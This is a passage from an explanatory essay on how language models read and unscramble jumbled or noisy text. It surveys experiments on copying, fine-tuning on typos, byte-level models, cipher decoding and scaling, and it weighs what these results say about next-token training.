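| Given one worked example | 87.5% (85%) | 12.4% (40%) | 0.1% (0%) | 78.8% |

The study's text reports 78.8 percent as a thinking-mode result, but its tables list it under non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, the instruction raised accuracy from 57.5 to 72.8 percent.

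With no instruction, Qwen3-30B solved 93 percent of the problems it had copied correctly. This doesn't prove that copying caused the success, because a problem that is easier to read is also easier to copy. The instruction and the worked example give better evidence, because they changed the prompt but not the problems. With the instruction, the model correctly copied and solved 158 problems that it had previously got wrong without making a copy. With the worked example, it did so for 196. But the instruction also told the model that the text contained meaningless characters, which might have helped even without a copy. Qwen3-30B also helped to classify its own answers, so the classification isn't fully independent.

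Without any instruction, the model solved a third of the problems for which it wrote no copy, so writing one isn't always necessary. When its copy was flawed, it solved 28 percent, which is no better than with no copy. The model seems to benefit from having a correct version of the problem to work from, not from the extra writing.

Models differ in how readily they use this strategy. With no instruction, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a copy for only 5 percent of the problems. The instruction raised this to 27 percent, but nearly all the copies had mistakes. With a worked example, it always wrote a copy and got about half of them right, which may be why the example raised its score so much. Heavier noise also limits how much an example helps Qwen3-30B. With two invisible characters after each visible one, the example raised accuracy only from 4.7 to 20.8 percent, and with three, from 2.6 to 8.5 percent.

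When Qwen3-30B copies the letters "t", "h" and "e" with invisible characters in between, it writes "the" as a single token, even when the copy in the worked example is spelled out one character at a time. A model chooses each token all at once, so it must have combined the three letters internally before writing "the".

The whole words in the output show that the model combined the letters. Zhuo and colleagues also take them as evidence that the model understands the noisy text before restoring it, instead of following a rule such as "skip every second character and copy the rest". The claim about understanding is too strong, because the model could combine the letters without understanding the sentence. It could also apply a skipping rule internally and output only the finished word. The model might combine the letters as it processes the problem, or only when it is about to write the word.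 Yang and colleagues' experiments favour the first possibility, at least for clean text split into characters, because the words appeared in the hidden states of the input.

A second argument against a fixed rule is that the model does worse as the noisy text gets longer, whereas a rule should work equally well throughout. Zhuo and colleagues compared the hidden states for noisy and clean versions of one problem and found that they differed more as the text went on. This suggests that the process becomes less reliable with length, but a single example is weak evidence, and even a simple rule might be harder for a model to apply to a long text.

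They also found attention heads in Qwen3-14B that gave most of their weight to the visible characters and little to the noise. The test text had three invisible characters after each visible one. In that condition, Qwen3-30B solved fewer than 3 percent of the problems without help. If Qwen3-14B did about as badly, it could partly separate the letters from the noise and still fail to read the text.

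## Training experiments: where the ability comes from

To find out why a model can unscramble words, researchers have to change its training and see how the ability changes. They can do this only with open models, so the experiments can identify possible sources of GPT-4's skill but can't confirm which were responsible.

### What might have taught GPT-4 to unscramble

The most obvious possible source of the ability is typing errors in web text. The web also contains material much closer to the test, such as anagram puzzles printed with their answers and copies of the jumbled paragraph from 2003. OpenAI may have added denoising tasks, in which a model learns to repair deliberately damaged text. Post-training may have included requests to correct badly spelled messages. A very large model may also learn things from ordinary text that a smaller one misses.

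Several of these could be true at once, and OpenAI hasn't published enough for anyone to choose between them.

Scrambled Bench contains some indirect evidence about denoising. A few of the models that Cao and colleagues tested, including Google's T5 and UL2 families, had learned largely this way, by filling in stretches of text that their developers had removed. Flan-T5-xxl is an instruction-tuned T5 model with about 11 billion parameters. Given three solved examples, it repaired 2 percent of the damage when each word's first and last letters stayed in place, while Llama-2-13b, a model of similar size, repaired 44 percent. When every letter could move, Flan-T5-xxl's answers were 136 edits from the originals and the scrambled passages were 135 edits away, so the model seems to have mostly copied its input.

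Yet Flan-T5-xxl did well on the news questions when the outer letters of each word stayed in place. It kept 74 percent of the gain from clean evidence, about as much as Llama-2-70b, so it could read this kind of text even though it didn't restore it. When every letter could move, it kept only 15 percent. Practice at filling gaps evidently doesn't guarantee an ability to unscramble words, but filling a gap is a different exercise from reordering letters. Deliberately including scrambled words in training might produce a very different result.

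### Fine-tuning Llama-2 on damaged text

Cao and colleagues tested two of the candidates directly by further training Llama-2-13b on three versions of articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. In the first, they fully scrambled 30 percent of the words longer than two letters in 60 percent of the samples, or 18 percent of such words overall. In the second, they altered the same share of words but imitated natural typing errors, keeping the first letter and swapping two neighbouring letters later in the word. They left the third version clean to measure how much of any change came from the extra training on Wikipedia alone.

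The model trained on ordinary next-token prediction. It never received a scrambled sentence together with its unscrambled version, and in damaged passages it had to predict the scrambled fragments as well as the intact text. Any improvement at restoring sentences therefore had to carry over from next-token prediction.

Training on the clean version barely changed most scores, except on the news questions. Training on the scrambled version improved the model on every task. Before this training, Llama-2-13b had a negative recovery rate on fully scrambled sentences, with or without examples. Afterwards its rate was positive and higher than that of Falcon-180b, which has about fourteen times as many parameters. Some practice with scrambled words therefore helped the small model more than extra size had helped Falcon. Falcon-180b had done poorly, though, recovering at most 13 percent of the damage,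 while GPT-4 had recovered 96 percent.

The typing-error version helped much less on the news questions and the dialogues, where it matched or slightly outperformed the original model. On the recovery task, it helped a lot when the first letter stayed in place. When the last letter stayed in place too, it did about as well as the version trained on full scrambles. Cao and colleagues report no comparable improvement for sentences where every letter could move. They infer that training on natural errors probably helps with unnatural ones, especially when the first and last letters are fixed.

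That inference is weaker than it seems, because the two kinds of damage overlap. The only way to scramble the inner letters of a four-letter word is to swap them, which is what the typing-error training did. A five-letter word with different inner letters has five possible inner scrambles, and two of them are neighbour swaps. By Sperduti and Moreo's count, about 44 percent of the words in the British National Corpus have three letters or fewer, and these stay intact. Much of the test therefore consisted of intact words and words damaged in a way the model had seen in training. Longer words did require the model to go beyond its training, since a six-letter word with different inner letters has 23 possible inner scrambles and only three are neighbour swaps.

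The typing-error recipe can turn "tokenization" into ten different strings, while fully scrambling its letters can produce almost 30 million. A model could memorise common typos one at a time, but it can't have memorised the scrambles of long words. The model trained on full scrambles must have learned something more general about letters, unless its improvement came mostly from short words like "the", which has only five wrong orders that a model could easily memorise.

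In this experiment, practice with typing errors carried over to mild scrambling but apparently not to the kind that GPT-4 handles so well. Typing errors may still have contributed to GPT-4's ability. GPT-4 is probably much larger than Llama-2-13b, and it presumably trained on far more errors, of many more kinds, than one neighbour swap per word. The fine-tuning may also have worked partly by bringing out knowledge of spelling that Llama-2 already had. To separate what training teaches from what it brings out, researchers would have to start with an untrained model.

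### Training from scratch on sorted letters

In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on English Wikipedia. The first received normal text. For the second, they put the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order, and for the third, they sorted all the letters. Words of fewer than four letters were left unchanged. Each model trained for 500,000 steps, which took about 20 hours. They then continued training the two models that received sorted text to two million steps. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

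| Training text | 500,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.712 | not trained |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

The models trained on sorted text do almost as well as the one trained on normal text. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting the inner letters only hides information, which longer training can recover, while sorting all the letters destroys some of it.

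I'm not convinced by the second half of this. At 500,000 steps, the model trained on words with all their letters sorted scored higher than the one trained with only the inner letters sorted, the opposite of what you'd expect if the lost information mattered. The later difference is 0.015, and scores on single tasks moved by more than that between checkpoints. On one task, the fully sorted model went from 0.840 to 0.868 and back. The comparison with normal text is also uneven, because the model trained on normal text never got the extra training.

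Sorting letters clearly hurt performance on one task, CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The normal model scored 0.195. After two million steps, the model with inner letters sorted scored 0.138 and the model with all letters sorted scored 0.083. The loss of word endings may be part of the reason. Sorting turns "walked" into "adeklw", which hides the "-ed" that marks the past tense.

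The main limitation of this experiment for explaining GPT-4's ability is that sorting scrambles a word the same way every time. With its inner letters sorted, "because" always becomes "bacesue". Sperduti and Moreo also built a new tokenizer for each kind of text, so "bacesue" has its own token. Their fourteen-word sample sentence takes 16 tokens in normal spelling, 19 with the inner letters sorted and 21 with all letters sorted. The models were in effect learning English in a consistent code. They never had to connect "bacesue" with "because", which a model trained on normal text must do when its input is scrambled. Randomly shuffling all seven letters would have spread "because" over 2,520 different strings, most of them very rare.

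The experiment does show that a model can learn a good deal of English without normal letter order, provided that each word keeps a stable form. Research on word order has had similar results. Cao and colleagues cite 2021 work by Koustuv Sinha and others, including a pretraining paper whose title ends "Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little". On some tasks, shuffling the words of a sentence made little difference to the models' answers. In both cases, we can conclude from a good score only that the task didn't need the missing order, not that the model could restore it.

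### How a model learns to spell its tokens

A model has to learn the spelling of its tokens from text, and one source of clues is that the tokenizer splits the same word in different ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and "Strawberry" into "Str", "aw" and "berry". The word splits into other pieces when written all in capitals, and a bracket or comma in front can change the first piece. The variants in the paper use 22 different tokens. Since the variants appear in similar sentences, a model predicts better if it treats them as the same word, and in doing so it can learn which pieces are interchangeable. Single letters are tokens too, so some of these connections link larger pieces to single letters. Texts that spell words out, such as explanations of acronyms, presumably help as well.

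This is a slow way to learn. According to the paper, the word "apple" appears 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary, with different capitals and spacing, and a model has to learn the spelling of each version. To test how much it helps to supply the spelling directly, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order. One model in each pair had ordinary embeddings, and the other had embeddings that also contained the token's letters. The table shows the results for the largest pair, with about 0.8 billion parameters outside the embeddings.

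| | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty on new text | 2.912 | 2.897 |
| Counting a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Naming the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reversing a word | 0% | 0% |

The spelling information more than doubled the score for counting letters but barely changed the average penalty. The researchers estimated that it helped about as much as 8 percent more computing would have. Itzhak and Levy had found almost no effect on learning speed in their own test, but that test could easily have missed an effect this small.

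The reversal result matters more for scrambled text. Neither model reversed any of the 100 words, and both usually wrote the word forwards instead. A model can evidently have the letters in its input and still be unable to rearrange them, so knowledge of spelling is at most part of what unscrambling requires. Both were small base models given three examples in the prompt, and a larger model might do better.

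The researchers also removed the information about each letter's position in the token. The model then received only an unordered collection of letters, and its penalty was 2.899, nearly as good as with the positions. If this holds up, the most useful part of spelling for predicting ordinary text is which letters a token contains, and that information survives scrambling. Differences of a few thousandths could easily be chance, though.

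### Reading bytes

If tokens were the main obstacle, a model that reads individual bytes should find scrambled text much easier. ByT5-xxl, the byte-level model in Scrambled Bench, failed to recover the text, but its developers had not trained it to follow instructions. Even with only 20 percent of words scrambled and three examples, its answers were 79 edits away from the originals. Copying the scrambled passage would have left about 27, so the model was not producing the right kind of answer.

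ByT5-xxl's results on the news questions are more informative. It got 73 percent right with clean passages, so it could do the task. It got 26 percent when every word was fully scrambled and 25 percent when the letters were random, which is no better than guessing. Even with direct access to the letters, it could extract almost nothing from a fully scrambled passage. When the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, it got 42 percent.

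Newer byte-level models have a better starting point because they are converted from finished models. *Nature* published the conversion method that LMU Munich describes in October 2026. An earlier preprint, *Bolmo* by Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), describes the method and its results. The researchers began with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They added a small network in front of it that reads bytes and groups them into patches about the size of the old tokens, and another behind it that turns the model's output back into bytes. They first trained these new parts to imitate the original model's behaviour while keeping the original fixed, then trained everything together on about 39 billion tokens' worth of text.

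Two sets of tasks tested the models' knowledge of letters, CUTE for English and EXECUTE for other languages. CUTE-style tasks include spelling words out and swapping, deleting or replacing letters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with roughly 6 to 11 billion parameters.

| Model | Reads | CUTE | EXECUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvaByte | Bytes | 50.8 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
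| TFree-Hat | Bytes | 54.2 | 41.6 | 47.9 |
| BLT | Bytes | 52.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| Olmo 3 | Tokens | 56.9 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Olmo 3 with the same extra training | Tokens | 72.9 | 69.2 | 71.0 |
| Bolmo, the converted Olmo 3 | Bytes | 78.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 |

Bolmo scores 19 points higher than Olmo 3, the model it came from. Olmo 3 gained 15 points from the same extra training while still reading tokens (fifth row), so the switch to bytes can explain only about 4 of the 19. The three older byte-level models, which their developers trained from scratch, do worse than the original Olmo 3.

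The extra training had such a large effect because Minixhofer and colleagues had included letter exercises in it. These exercises in spelling, reversing, swapping, deleting and replacing used 150,000 English words that don't occur in the CUTE test. They came to about 75 million tokens, or 0.04 percent of the training text. The researchers report that without such exercises, their byte-level models didn't pick up this knowledge of letters in the short training they were given. In a smaller model, Bolmo 1B, nearly all of the improvement came in the second stage of training. After the first stage, in which it learned to read bytes but its main part stayed fixed, it scored about 29 percent on CUTE, compared with 27.5 percent for the original model. After the second stage, it scored 60 percent.

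To explain the older byte-level models' results, Minixhofer and colleagues point to a hypothesis from a 2025 paper by Cosma and others that models learn about characters mainly through scale, meaning more parameters and more training text. Olmo 3 probably trained on much more text than the older models, which could make up for its lack of direct access to letters. Minixhofer and colleagues add that models that read bytes learn about characters sooner. Bolmo's 4-point lead over the retrained Olmo 3 fits that claim, but this is only one comparison.

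Fine-tuning can also quickly improve how well models handle strings without changing how they split text into tokens. In *StringLLM* (2024), three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gained between 39 and 57 points on string-processing tasks after fine-tuning, while their scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's score on strings of random characters rose from 22 to 67 percent. However, the models solved these tasks by writing short programs. A program can reverse a string without the model knowing the string's letters, so some of the gain may have come from better programming.

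These tests show that a little practice with letters can make a model much better at handling them, and that the improvement can carry over to other languages. The letter exercises were entirely in English, yet the retrained Olmo 3 improved by 14 points on the multilingual EXECUTE benchmark, nearly as much as the 16 points it gained in English. None of the tests involved restoring a scrambled sentence, so they don't show that Bolmo could do what GPT-4 did.

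Since the second stage used less than a quarter of the prepared text, Olmo 3 probably processed only about 17 million tokens of exercises, or roughly a hundred novels' worth. GPT-4's training data could easily have contained that much text from word puzzles, spelling lessons and corrected typos, so it may have been trained to unscramble text without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

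## The argument over the training objective

When people say that an ability goes "beyond the training objective", they can mean that the training loss never rewarded it, that the training data contained no examples of it, or that the developers didn't intend it. One can be true without the others. For example, a model that learns insults from web forums was trained on examples of them and rewarded for predicting them, even though its developers didn't intend it to learn them.

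### Intention, data and reward

OpenAI probably didn't intend GPT-4 to unscramble text, but the company's intentions are irrelevant to how hard the skill was to learn or how far it goes beyond what GPT-4 had practised.

Whether the training data contained examples depends on how close an example has to be. The web has anagram puzzles with answers, so GPT-4's training data probably included the general kind of task. It can't have included most of the particular strings, because long words can be scrambled in too many ways. The answer is even less clear for later models, because Cao and colleagues' paper has been online since 2023 with its scrambled sentences and their solutions, and anyone training a model on recent web text may have included it.

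To see whether the loss rewards unscrambling, suppose a web page contains a garbled passage followed by a normal sentence that depends on it. A model that can't read the passage gives the next token a probability of 0.02, and a model that can read it gives 0.2. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the two penalties differ by:

$$-\ln 0.02 - (-\ln 0.2) \approx 3.91 - 1.61 = 2.30$$

Reading the passage lowers the penalty on that token by 2.3 nats. If one token in 100,000 is like this, the average reduction is 0.000023 nats per token. The frequency is made up for illustration, but the reduction would be tiny at any plausible frequency. Adding spelling to a model's embeddings lowered its average penalty by 0.015 nats, about 650 times as much. A developer watching the average would never notice whether a model had learned to read scrambled text. But ten trillion tokens of training text would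 include 100 million tokens like this one, so training would still reward the ability many times.

Training also gives a model some reward for guessing a scrambled word before it ends. A model that has processed "aotznoenit" and guessed "tokenization" can work out that only a "k" and an "i" are left, which helps it predict the next letters. Training on pages that print a puzzle before its solution directly rewards writing out the restored text.

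None of this shows that training will produce the skill. Each update is meant to reduce the penalty on the current batch, and nearly all of that penalty comes from ordinary text. Unscrambling also requires the model to know how its fragments are spelled, match their letters to a whole word, and use context to choose between candidates. Any one of these abilities may be of little use on scrambled text without the others. But spelling and context help in predicting all sorts of text, so training could build these abilities for other reasons and leave only a small step to unscrambling. That would explain how such rare text could affect training at all. The last step still isn't guaranteed, and fine-tuning Llama-2-13b on typing errors apparently didn't enable it to restore full scrambles.

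### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

Even if next-token prediction can produce a decoding skill, it may affect how the skill works. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested for this effect with tasks in which probability shouldn't matter. One used the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In rot-13, a version people use online to hide spoilers, each letter moves 13 places, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Reversing the shift gives the one right answer, whatever the words mean.

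The researchers took 100 sentences from GlobalVoices, a news site. They made a less likely version of each by replacing some words with odd ones that had the same number of letters and tokens, and an even less likely version by shuffling the words of the result:

| Likelihood | Example |
|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
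| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences perfectly, but only 13 percent of the least likely ones. When reversing the order of the words in a list, it was 97 percent accurate if the answer was a likely sentence and 53 percent accurate if it wasn't.

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule, which combines how well an answer fits the input with how likely it is as English. If a model had mastered the cipher, no wrong answer would fit the input at all, so it wouldn't matter how likely the right one was. If its grasp of the cipher were weaker, several answers would seem possible, and it would tend to give the most likely one. The researchers claim only that the model should behave as if it were doing this calculation, not that it does.

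Poor knowledge of spelling is not a good alternative explanation, because in a separate test GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 words that its tokenizer keeps whole. That test is also much better evidence about GPT-4's knowledge of letters than the older work on RoBERTa and GPT-2.

The errors fit the prediction too. When the researchers changed one word of a likely sentence, so that it ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". In sentences altered this way, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the expected word more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10 places, which is rare online, GPT-4's answers were on average 68.4 edits from the right ones, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Some answers had nothing to do with the input, including one that was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

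GPT-4 may have performed fairly similarly on rot-13 and scrambled text, even though it scored 51 percent on likely sentences in rot-13 and had a 96 percent recovery rate on scrambled news. The rot-13 score counts a decoded sentence as a failure if even one letter is wrong. GPT-4's answers were 3.4 edits from correct on rot-13 and 5.5 edits from correct on fully scrambled passages.

### Reasoning models and newer tests

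In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92 percent of the likeliest sentences and 47 percent of the least likely. Both scores were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller. o1 also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. It handled a shift of 12 about as well as the much more common 13 when the sentences were likely, but did worse with 12 when they were less likely.

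In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) compared how well GPT-4o decoded English words and nonsense words, using 25 texts of each kind at each of several shifts.

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the enciphered forms of certain words with a shift of 3, because that shift is the most common in web text. This may explain part of its perfect score with that shift. But with a shift of 6, for which it would have had fewer examples to memorise, GPT-4o also decoded English twice as well as nonsense. A general preference for real words, which McCoy and colleagues' account predicts, explains both results.

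Musawi and Lu also found that GPT-4o could write out the rule correctly but still fail to apply it. When they asked it for a table of letter substitutions before the answer, the tables were almost always correct. Yet with a shift of 9, GPT-4o got only 2 percent of the English texts right, averaged over encoding and decoding.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives an example of how local the preference for likely text can be. A model decoded "Patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations", then decoded the rest of the sentence, which is about monitoring blood pressure, with one other error ("your" for "their"). The model's opening is plausible on its own but doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. The model had to write it before it had written anything about blood pressure.

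### What this predicts for scrambled text

If the same tendency affects unscrambling, models should restore unlikely sentences less accurately than likely ones, and have particular trouble with names and numbers. Cao and colleagues' recovery task can't test this, because all its passages were recent news and the numerals stayed intact. GPT-4's 96 percent may therefore be close to the best it could do, and its score on odd sentences could be much lower.

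The nearest evidence comes from *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 models on 262 short texts, such as invented personal and financial records, each encoded in nine ways. The models got three solved examples and had to work out the rule. One cipher moves the first three letters of each word to the end, so that "carries" becomes "riescar". Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 39 percent of these texts without error, o1 restored 30 percent, and GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 restored 8 percent each.

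Li and colleagues noticed that models often replaced a word with a synonym, which suggests that they decoded part of the text and guessed the rest. To make guessing harder, the researchers added irregularities to the 40 most predictable texts. For example, "Card Number: 9876 5432 1098 7654" became "Card Numbr: 9876 54-32 1098 765four". The table shows the percentage of texts that models restored perfectly, both averaged over six ciphers and for the cipher that moves each letter three places.

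| Model | Six ciphers, original text | Six ciphers, irregular text | Three letters moved, original text | Three letters moved, irregular text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.2 | 25.1 | 35.0 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.5 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 24.3 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.1 | 4.8 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 0 |

Every model's average fell by more than half. Some of the irregular texts are longer than the originals, which could also lower the scores. The extra length can't explain much of Claude's drop, because in another test its accuracy was almost the same on texts of about 70 and 180 characters. A model that silently corrects "Numbr" fails the test, and a preference for likely text would lead it to make that correction.

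Both chat and reasoning models often got names wrong. Accuracy also fell when Li and colleagues encoded digits as well as letters, from 65 to 25 percent for Claude and from 42 to 22 percent for DeepSeek-R1. But encoding the digits gave the models an extra rule to work out, and none of the five ciphers in this comparison rearranged characters, so the result is weak evidence about scrambling.

A random scramble differs from all these ciphers because no rule undoes it, so even a perfect reader would do worse on unlikely text. If someone scrambles "marital arts", the best guess is "martial arts", which is wrong. The letters of "amRh" can be arranged in six ways that begin with R, and a reader who chooses "Rahm" is relying on having heard of the golfer. A scrambled phone number can't be recovered. A lower score on names and numbers therefore wouldn't by itself show that next-token training had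 distorted anything.

A better test would scramble words whose letters rule out the expected answer. For example, "own" is the natural ending to "a bridge of their own", but the letters of "owl" can't spell it. If a model restored a scrambled "owl" as "own" there, the probability of the phrase would have overridden the letters. Scrambling McCoy and colleagues' three sets of sentences would be a simple way to run this test on a larger scale.

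The models in these cipher studies date from 2023 to early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the studies with the reasoning models of 2026. Current models may well make far fewer errors. McCoy and colleagues' account predicts only where the remaining errors will be.

### Can predicting text take more skill than writing it?

These experiments bear on a broader disagreement about how much a model can learn from text that people wrote. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that learning from such text doesn't limit a model to the writers' abilities. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The page's writer only has to multiply the primes, but a model predicting them from the product has to factor it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, a scientist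 can report the result of an experiment without having been able to predict it. Yudkowsky argues that the training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement past the writers' level, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 can make such predictions.

Scrambled text is a small, realistic case of the same thing. Someone can scramble a sentence with a few lines of code without being able to unscramble it. If the original appears after the scrambled version, a model has to unscramble the sentence to predict the original well. The model has nothing to unscramble when the original comes first, just as a product is easy to predict when its primes come first.

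Several comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object that we can infer little about what a real network will learn from the fact that its training rewards perfect prediction. The network's size and training text are limited, so, as in the log-loss example, it may never come close to the skills that the loss would reward. Another commenter rejects Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human, because brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant to compare the tasks in the abstract, only to answer the argument that a model trained to imitate people can't surpass them.

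One commenter accepts that GPT is literally a predictor but finds "imitator" a better guide to what it can do. If someone asks for a strange variant of a known algorithm, its being unlike anything on the web is a good reason to expect GPT to fail. The cipher results support this rule of thumb, since GPT-4 did much better with rot-13 than with a shift of 2, which is no more complicated but about 60 times rarer online. But the rule would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail on scrambled text, since people rarely write sentences with every letter out of place.

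Pattern completion can't fully explain these feats. The best evidence for it is that the models' errors look like completions. A person who knew how to decode rot-13 wouldn't turn "owl" into "own" any more often than the reverse, and wouldn't answer with a line from Hamlet. But GPT-4 decoded 13 percent of the shuffled sentences perfectly, and o1 decoded 47 percent of the least likely ones. Nobody could guess "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" from a general sense of English, so the models must have got those words from the letters.

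Much of the dispute depends on what "pattern completion" means. If it means recalling stored strings, it can't be a general explanation of GPT-4's success, because text can be scrambled in too many ways for a model to have stored them all. If it means finding the most probable sentence that fits the letters, it is still a skill, because an ideal reader of scrambled text would do the same. GPT-4's success also doesn't clearly show more skill than the writers of its training text had, since a patient person might restore the same text more slowly.

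### What post-training changes

A later comment on Yudkowsky's post calls the question academic by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data and reinforcement learning to training on human text. A model can be rewarded for a correct answer even if no person could have written it, so human text sets no obvious limit on what such a model can learn. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion but makes his argument about prediction less necessary.

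Reinforcement learning should also weaken the pull towards likely text, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it is probable. o1 scored more than three times as high as GPT-4 on the least likely sentences, but likelihood still made a large difference to its scores. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may still favour probable words as it writes, including in its hidden reasoning, or that it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers. Models can also improve without training for reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, had the best overall score on CipherBank, ahead of o1.

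Post-training also makes it harder to say what developers intended. When OpenAI released o1, it demonstrated the model on a cipher puzzle, and Li and colleagues based one of their ciphers on that puzzle. On that cipher, o1 restored 50 percent of the texts, DeepSeek-R1 24 percent and GPT-4o none. OpenAI may have trained o1 on such puzzles, in which case its skill with ciphers was intended.

GPT-4 had been through post-training too when Cao and colleagues tested it. McCoy and colleagues set that stage aside in their first study, reasoning that next-word prediction takes up far more of the training and probably does more to shape the model. That is a reasonable guess, but a short stage can have a large effect on one skill. Training on a few thousand requests to fix garbled messages might have been enough to turn a partial ability to read scrambled words into a reliable ability to restore them.

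## Scaling studies: could the ability have been forecast?

Nobody outside OpenAI can trace how GPT-4 learned to restore scrambled text, but earlier models' scores on similar tasks are public. If those scores rose steadily with model size, someone could have predicted the ability without knowing its cause.

### Five letter tasks in 2020

OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), almost three years before GPT-4 came out. The researchers trained models of several sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them on five tasks that involved recovering a damaged word. Each task used 10,000 of the most common English words with 5 to 14 letters. The table shows the percentage of words that the largest model recovered.

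| Damage | Example | No solved examples | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A space or symbol between all letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n (succession) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| All but the first two and last two letters shuffled | opoepnnt (opponent) | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab (inevitably) | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| All but the first and last letters shuffled | criroptuon (corruption) | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
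| Letters reversed | stcejbo (objects) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The fourth task is KFL applied to single words, with no surrounding sentence for context. The second task is easier than it looks, because five-letter words have only one letter free to move, so they stay the same. Unless the researchers removed such words, the model could get them right by copying.

With 100 solved examples in the prompt, scores generally rose smoothly with model size, except on reversal, which no model could do. The largest model could rarely do any of the tasks without examples, and the researchers thought such artificial tasks unlikely to appear in the training data, though they couldn't rule it out. They concluded that the model seems to learn the tasks from the prompt. But the examples can't have taught it how thousands of other words are spelled, so it must have already learned a good deal about letters. The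 examples may mainly have shown it how to use what it had learned.

The researchers also saw why the result was odd. A token covered about 0.7 words on average, so the model had to know which letters its tokens contained. They added that unscrambling requires some search, because no fixed rule turns the scrambled letters into the answer. They had therefore described the central puzzle about GPT-4 and scrambled text by 2020, though only for single words.

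### From smooth improvement to "emergent ability"

The unscrambling task in BIG-bench used full anagrams. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the same task and gives its description, with the example "ormf", for which the answer is "form". The description says the answer must have the right letters and be a real English word, but "from" also meets both conditions. It also calls the task reasonably easy for people, although participants in anagram experiments often solve little more than half of the anagrams.

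*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the task well known. (This is a different Wei from the one whose team measured hidden states in Llama.) The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises well above it. Recovering a word from its scrambled letters is one of the paper's eight main cases of abilities that emerge when a model is given a few solved examples, in this case two.

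According to Wei, Tay and colleagues, unscrambling began to improve sharply at about the same scale as simple arithmetic. Arithmetic did so at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations in GPT-3, and at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations in LaMDA, a family of Google models. A forecast for LaMDA based on GPT-3's threshold would therefore have been too low by a factor of five.

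OpenAI found that GPT-3's performance on scrambled words generally improved smoothly with model size, while Wei, Tay and colleagues found a sudden rise. OpenAI gave 100 examples and left some letters in place, whereas the BIG-bench test gave two examples and could move every letter. The harder test probably kept scores near zero up to a larger model size, which would make the later rise look more sudden.

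A flat curve is also easy to misread as a limit. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design or its next-token objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later beat chance without the design changes OpenAI had proposed.

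Factors other than size also matter. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They also cite a model that showed emergent performance on several BIG-bench tasks after a short extra stage of denoising training. This gives some support to Cao and colleagues' idea that denoising training might explain GPT-4's skill, although the denoising-trained models in Scrambled Bench did badly.

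### How a scoring rule can create a jump

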